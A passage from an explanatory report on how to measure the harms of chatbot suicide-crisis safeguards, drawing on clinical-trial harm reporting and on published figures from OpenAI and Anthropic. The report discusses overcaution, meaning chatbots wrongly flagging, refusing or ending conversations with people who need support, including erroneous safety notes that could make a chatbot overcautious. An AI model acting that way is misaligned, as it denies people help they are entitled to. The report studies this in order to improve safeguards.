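| Washington, HB 2225 | Number of crisis referrals; protocols and safeguards | The public, on the company's website and in the app |
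| California, AB 1988 (bill) | Crisis messages detected; length and conditions of each pause; what the company did next | Office of Suicide Prevention |

A count of referrals is hard to interpret because a high number could mean that many users are in crisis, that the detector is very sensitive, or that the chatbot repeats itself. In the Nepal tests, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave about 11 referrals in a typical conversation, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave about one to the same scripted user. If companies counted every referral, Google would report about 11 times as many as Anthropic for the same amount of distress.

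The count has some value because a company can produce it without collecting any new personal data, and a sudden fall might reveal that a safeguard had stopped working. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would also have required regular outside audits and figures on how often suicidal thoughts came up in conversations. Even those figures would not have shown what happened to people afterward.

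SB 1119 may come closer to measuring these harms. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must assess risks to children every year, including the likelihood of harm. An assessor could reasonably include harm from time limits and alerts to parents. Independent auditors will check whether companies comply, but their reports will be confidential. The public will get only an annual report from the attorney general, starting in 2028. SB 1119 also seems to leave SB 243's reporting rules unchanged, since LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) doesn't list the section containing them among those the bill amends.

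This may be the simplest cause to fix. A legislature could add a line requiring large operators to follow up with a sample of users, and delete the word "only". Companies could publish follow-up results without a change in the law, because SB 243 restricts what goes into the state report, not what companies publish.

### The same gap in psychotherapy research

Medicine has had the same problem. In 2014, Jonsson, Alaie and colleagues reviewed 132 randomised trials of psychological treatments. Only 28 (21%) showed any sign of having monitored patients for harm, and four (3%) described both the adverse events and how the researchers had collected them. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) cites a similar finding about mental health research, where harm reporting was adequate in 21.4% of the drug trials and in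 none of the others.

Researchers have had guidance on reporting harms since 2004, when the group behind CONSORT, the main standard for reporting trials, published ten recommendations. Among other things, researchers should define the harms they are looking for, explain how they will monitor them, and say so explicitly if they find none. In *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues (2013) examined seven reviews of how well trials across medicine followed these recommendations, and found that adherence was inadequate and variable.

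Reporting standards have since improved more clearly than reporting practice. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that researchers should report all adverse events, but it still describes many reports as inadequate. Mild harms, such as an evening spent feeling rejected by a chatbot, are especially easy to leave out. In a comparison the paper cites, journal articles on cancer trials under-reported the less serious events relative to the data researchers had submitted to the sponsor.

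Klatte, Strauss and colleagues (2018) still wrote in *Adverse effects of psychotherapy* that much less was known about psychotherapy's harms than about its benefits, and they planned a review to compare harms in treated and control groups. Some newer trials do measure harms. *Anna vs. Judith*, for example, used the Negative Effects Questionnaire. But a review in a related field, *Incremental efficacy systematic review and meta-analysis of psilocybin-for-depression RCTs*, rated harm reporting as low or very low in six of nine trials. None of the nine described both a plan for monitoring harms and rules for stopping the trial because of them.

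Drug trials probably do better partly because drug companies need a licence, and regulators expect safety data before granting one. A new talking therapy or crisis script doesn't need a licence. The history of CONSORT suggests that voluntary guidance on measuring a safeguard's harms would help only slowly unless someone checked whether companies followed it.

### Good reasons for not measuring

Some reasons for not measuring these harms are legitimate. Messages about suicide are among the most sensitive data a company can hold. To find out whether a user later needed hospital care, a researcher has to know who the user is, and many people confide in a chatbot because they can stay anonymous. The measurement itself would do harm if users believed the company was checking their medical records, because some would stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

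Morrin and colleagues answer the privacy argument by proposing that people choose to donate their transcripts and agree to have them linked to their health records. Researchers can store names separately from the data and work in a secure environment, so that the company never sees the medical records. This protects privacy fairly well, but it leaves out everyone who declines. The privacy argument is also weaker for a company that already scans conversations for signs of suicide and alerts parents. Such a company already uses the data to intervene, so it can't easily argue that checking the results would be too intrusive.

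Follow-up can also be unwelcome because a message the next morning may bring back a bad night or appear on a phone that someone else can see. Studies have generally found that asking people about suicidal thoughts doesn't make those thoughts worse, but the questions have usually come from a researcher or clinician, not from an app that had just cut the person off. A company could let people choose in advance how it may contact them, keep the first message neutral, and stop if they don't reply.

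The last problem is that the worst outcomes are rare. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* accepts that randomised trials cannot detect differences in rare harms. But even a small company can measure a more common outcome. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users write something that points to suicidal planning or intent. If that rate applies to a company with 50,000 weekly users, it amounts to about 75 people a week. That is too few to measure self-harm reliably, but if a fair share of them answered one question, the company could learn within a few months whether most people who got its script still felt able to ask somebody for help.

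## How a developer could keep the account

A company has to start measuring a safeguard's harms before launch, because it can't find out later how people would have fared without it. Suppose a company with 300,000 weekly users plans to add a classifier, a small model that scans messages for acute distress. At present, the company's chatbot suggests a crisis line and continues the conversation. Under the new rule, the classifier would end the conversation and show the crisis line's number. The company expects the rule to affect about 400 new people a week. All figures in this example are invented.

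### Before launch

The company writes a plan and gives a dated copy to someone outside the company, so that nobody can change the plan unnoticed after the results come in.

| Entry | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Expected benefits | Fewer conversations drift into danger; more people contact a crisis service or someone they trust |
| Expected harms | People feel rejected and stop asking for help; people flagged by mistake lose a useful conversation; some move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards |
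| Comparison | Similar people in regions where the rule has not started |
| Outcomes | Mainly a score for suicidal thoughts; also contact with people or services, willingness to ask for help again, hospital care for self-harm, and deaths |
| Time window | One day, four weeks and six months |
| Result that reverses the decision | After six months, the four-week score is worse than in the waiting regions by 0.1 standard deviations or more |

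A developer can write down a possible harm without predicting that it will happen. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, quote an example from a trial of exercise for older people, where the researchers wrote that exercise might prevent falls by improving balance, or cause them by giving people more opportunities to fall. The ending rule could likewise push people towards a crisis line or put them off asking anyone for help.

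A developer has to look for a harm over the period when it is likely to appear. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that looked for a reaction to the blood thinner heparin on days one to five after surgery. The reaction usually appears between days five and 14, so the trial could hardly have found it. A company would make the same mistake if it ended a conversation and asked an hour later whether the user was avoiding help.

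A reversal rule that requires proof of harm can leave a useless safeguard in place for years. The company could add an expiry date, so that the ending rule lapses after a year unless people in the launch regions are doing better.

Before launch, the company should also appoint an independent data monitoring board. In medicine, this is a few people, usually clinicians and statisticians, who see the results for each group during a trial and can recommend stopping it. The people running the trial normally don't see these results, because they might stop it during a lucky run or change what they measure. For a chatbot, the board should include someone who has been through a suicidal crisis. The company should publish the board's charter, including who can overrule it.

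### At launch

The rule starts in half of the regions. In the others, the classifier runs silently and records whom it would have flagged, while the chatbot still suggests a crisis line and keeps talking. This record lets the company compare flagged users in both halves, rather than comparing people in acute distress with users in general. If 40% of those flagged agree to follow-up and answer, the company will have about 2,000 answers from each half after six months, enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations if the regions are otherwise alike.

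For every trigger, the company logs the time, the classifier's score, the language, the versions of the model and the script, and whether the user opened a new chat within the hour. The log doesn't need the text of the conversation. The model version matters because companies change models often. Naito limited the study of GPT-4o's removal to 48 hours because outsiders couldn't tell which version of GPT-5 people were using after that. The company can tell if it has logged the version.

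In the launch regions, the developer also randomly assigns people to an abrupt or a gentler ending, as in the trial of refusal styles. This part should run only if the board considers both versions acceptable, and should include only people who agreed beforehand. Collecting enough answers would take about nine months. Comparing regions estimates the effect of ending conversations at all, and comparing versions estimates delivery harm.

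### After launch

The company contacts people outside the app, by whatever method they chose when they agreed. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 answer, and 15% of these say they are now less likely to ask anyone for help. The company then picks 100 of the 300 silent people at random and tries harder to reach them, for example by offering a larger payment. If 80 answer and 40% of them report the same thing, the estimate for all 1,000 becomes:

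**0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 40% = 22.5%**

The first round of answers missed a third of the harm. The second estimate is still uncertain, because 20 of the 100 never replied. The total would be about 20% if none of the 20 had become less willing to ask for help, and 26% if all of them had. The company should do the same in the waiting regions, since some people there will have become less willing too.

The developer should also review serious cases individually. Doctors distinguish an adverse event from an adverse reaction. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) uses the second term only for events attributed to the treatment. To decide whether a drug caused an event, doctors often use the Naranjo scale, published in 1981. Its ten questions include whether the event came after the drug, whether it eased when the patient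 stopped taking the drug, and whether something else could explain it. The total score rates the drug as a doubtful, possible, probable or definite cause.

The scale would be little help in assessing a self-harm injury on the night after an ended conversation. The case would gain two points for timing and lose one because other causes are possible. Most of the remaining questions, such as the one about drug levels in the blood, don't apply. Nearly every such case would therefore score one, the lowest total that counts as "possible".

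Junqueira and colleagues warn that in medicine this kind of judgement has limited value if reviewers apply it inconsistently, and that it can be biased if they know which treatment the patient had. The company should therefore hide from its reviewers which ending each person got. It should use their verdicts to find problems, and count harms by comparing the groups.

Case review is very good at finding problems that can be recognized without a comparison group. If three people in one country report that the crisis number didn't work, the company can fix it the same day. But reading cases is slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with disturbing ChatGPT conversations. So a company could review every death and hospital admission it learns of, plus a small random sample of ordinary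 cases in which the intervention triggered.

### Monitoring that doesn't end

Drug regulators keep looking for harms after approving a drug, because trials are often too small and too short to find rare harms and tend to exclude the sickest patients. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report suspected reactions. Patients can now report them too.

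Reports of drug reactions can't reliably show how common a reaction is, since nobody knows how many people had it and didn't report it. Analysts therefore check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The chatbot company could do this with complaints. Suppose 15% of 400 complaints about ended conversations mention giving up on getting help, compared with 1% of 10,000 complaints about everything else. The company should investigate a ratio that high. But the ratio doesn't mean that 15% of the people cut off gave up on getting help, and news coverage could raise it by encouraging people to complain.

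Monitoring also has to restart when the model changes, because a result from a March trial of the ending rule might not hold for the model people use in September. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones. Updates to the standing instructions for the Claude.ai app largely fixed the problem, but other companies' apps that run the same models under different instructions may not have had that fix.

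### Reporting the results

CONSORT Harms 2022 is the updated guidance on reporting harms in randomised trials. Most of its changes add "benefits and harms" where the main CONSORT checklist mentioned outcomes. Under its three new items, researchers should describe how they found harms they had not planned to look for, explain why they left out any outcome and where readers can find the data, and report zero events if they observed no harm.

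A count of zero should come with the number of people checked. If the company traced all 5,200 people whom the rule cut off in six months and none had died, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700. This upper limit, with 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of people traced.

Other parts of the guidance suit chatbots well:

- **No minimum frequency.** Some researchers report only harms that affect at least 5% of participants. Under that rule, the company could leave out a harm that affected 4% of the 5,200, or 208 people.
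- **Careful grouping.** A broad category can hide a serious harm among mild ones. "Negative experience" might combine brief annoyance with a decision never to ask for help again.
- **Minor harms to people at low risk.** For treatments given to healthy people, such as screening, even small harms can outweigh the benefit. People flagged by mistake are in this position.
- **No claims of being "safe".** The word can suggest that a treatment does no harm, or that somebody has judged the benefits to be larger.

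OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) uses "safe response" to mean one that matches what the company intended. Testing for that is reasonable, but a reader could easily take the term to mean that nobody got hurt.

A chatbot company that followed such guidance properly would be doing better than many medical researchers, who still don't follow it. Junqueira and colleagues found that adherence to the items in the 2004 version ranged from 9% to 69% across 522 trials. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* (2024) checked eight trials against the 2022 version, and the median trial met half of the items.

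### When support has to end for good

The ending rule closes one conversation, but if the company later withdrew a companion feature altogether, it would need an off-boarding plan to help people leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that users organised digital funerals when the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023.

| Step | What the company would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Give the date and the reason weeks ahead, and say whether the decision is final | Clinical custom; planned endings go with better outcomes in therapy, but nobody has shown that notice causes them |
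| Taper | Reduce access gradually, to a fixed end date | Clinical custom; no trial has compared gradual and abrupt endings for chatbots |
| Overlap | Run the old and new versions side by side for a short time | Proposed by Naito; untested |
| Export of records | Let people save their conversations | Loosely borrowed from the transfer of clinical notes; untested |
| Handover to people | Refer people to services that have agreed to take them, and ask what might stop them from going | Some randomised evidence on referral messages, with conflicting results |
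| Later check | Ask how people are doing after a month, and offer help again | Clinical custom; untested for chatbots |

It takes a developer almost no effort to say whether an ending is final. Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw on research into ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. A companion that still answers but has a different personality can cause this kind of loss, which may help explain why some users get stuck trying to fix it. Their proposed designs include a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan that users know about from the start. They have not tested whether this design reduces grief.

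A person who exports their conversations with a companion might keep them as they would old letters, or load them into another chatbot to recreate the companion there. Recreating it would ease the loss, but could also defeat the purpose of the withdrawal if the companion was harming the person. It is also unclear how much Naito's overlap period would help people cope, because Naito recommends it partly to soften backlash, and fewer complaints on a forum don't prove that people are coping better.

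In an acute crisis there is no time for advance notice or a taper, so the company has to rely on the handover and the later check. A July 2026 OpenAI post describes one kind of handover. ChatGPT can notify parents of possible self-harm, and OpenAI was extending these alerts to cases where it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. A parent then at least knows the teenager has lost access.

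### What companies publish now

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about distress than the law requires, but most of it is about what their chatbots write. The table covers the companies' main posts on distress from 2025 and 2026, using the terms from the sum for net harm.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| p, share of users at risk | 0.15% a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent | Blank |
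| s, share of them caught | Scores for replies, but no catch rate for the detector | Scores for replies, but no catch rate for the detector |
| f, false-alarm rate | Blank | Refusals of harmless test requests, but no rate for the crisis banner |
| r, risk without the safeguard | Blank | Blank |
| e, fraction of risk removed | Blank | Blank |
| c, risk added for people rightly flagged | Blank | Blank |
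| d, risk added for people wrongly flagged | A check on the quality of ordinary chats | Blank |

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations, but it gave no figure for the false positives or the share caught. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that its updated model replied as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50%. The score doesn't measure whether anyone became less reliant, or how those who did felt about it.

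In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. In tests on suicide and self-harm spread over several conversations, the notes improved the rate of intended replies by 39%. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This finding comes closest to an estimate of d, but it covers users in general, not people whom a note wrongly describes as a risk. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and an error could make ChatGPT overcautious in several later conversations.

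Anthropic takes a different approach and tolerates false alarms. When a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, the Claude app shows a banner with crisis services and the conversation continues. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather "offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. This policy is sensible if an unneeded banner does almost no harm. That is probably true for most people, but Anthropic has published no measurement of it. Anthropic doesn't share conversations with the helplines, which protects privacy, so to learn whether users contacted one, it would probably have to ask them.

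In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless test requests about suicide and self-harm, and replied appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The longer tests penalise both refusing too much and revealing too much, so a reader can't tell how much of the other 14% came from each mistake, although the two would hurt different people.

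Anthropic's rule on ending conversations is also directly relevant to the invented safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), these models can end a chat as a last resort when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, or when the user asks them to. Anthropic introduced this mainly to protect the models' own welfare, in case they have any, rather than as a safeguard for users. But Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. California's AB 1988 would require roughly the opposite, a pause after a second message showing intent to cause such harm.

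Anthropic's rule also limits the harm from a wrong decision, because the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The post doesn't report how often Claude ends conversations, how often it does so by mistake, or whether distressed people are among those affected. The ban on ending conversations also rests on judgement, since nobody has compared outcomes with and without it.

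### Cost and legal risk

A small firm can't afford the full procedure, but it can log its triggers, ask people one question and pool the results with other firms. Suppose a firm's crisis rule acts on 75 new people a week and 30% of them agree to take part and answer. The firm would take more than two and a half years to collect the 3,060 answers needed to detect a rise from 40% to 45% in contact with people or services. Twenty such firms using the same question and two scripts would take about seven weeks. A trade body or a university could write the question and scripts once for all of them.

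Legal exposure is a harder problem because it gives companies a reason not to ask people whether a safeguard hurt them. OpenAI reports that a California court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more.

American hospitals had a similar problem. A 2005 federal law mostly protects the reports they make to approved patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits, but it doesn't protect patients' original medical records. A law for chatbots could similarly protect follow-up surveys and case reviews but leave conversations and trigger logs open to courts. The protection should apply only if a company shares the results with an outside body, because otherwise companies could use it to hide them. Until such a law exists, a company that follows this procedure takes a legal risk that its less careful competitors avoid.

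### Outside checks

Companies that evaluate their own products may leave out bad results even when rules forbid it. Junqueira and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the deaths and suicides in psychiatric drug trials were missing from the published reports. Drug trials have regulators, ethics boards and registries, none of which cover a chatbot company's blog posts.

Outside testers have already found problems that were missing from companies' own reports. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers both the failed alerts and OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Common Sense Media lists what OpenAI had not disclosed, including how long alerts take, how often they fail to send and how many families have linked accounts. But these testers can only see a chatbot's replies and whether an alert arrives. Simula's *CAISS analysis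 of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how transparent and verifiable the reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but doesn't test the models.

An auditor would need the dated plan, the trigger logs, and permission to contact a random sample of the people the safeguard acted on. The random sample matters most, because a company that chooses the sample can leave out everyone who deleted their account. Companies shouldn't choose their auditors either, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors and charge the companies for them.

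Audits of one company at a time will still miss rare harms. If 30 companies the size of the invented one each traced 5,200 people, their combined data could rule out a death rate above about 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in 1,700 for one company. Shared reports would also reveal harms that involve more than one product, such as when a user leaves one chatbot after a refusal and comes to harm while using the next.

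Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians run part of this system by filing brief reports on episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to. They want to move from anecdotes to "denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians will see some of the people who have deleted the app, but they can't supply a denominator. Companies would have to disclose how many people their safeguards acted on to provide one, and both sides would need to define an episode the same way. Clinicians would also have to ask patients both whether a chatbot had encouraged them and whether one had cut them off, or the shared data would again record mainly the harms of using chatbots.
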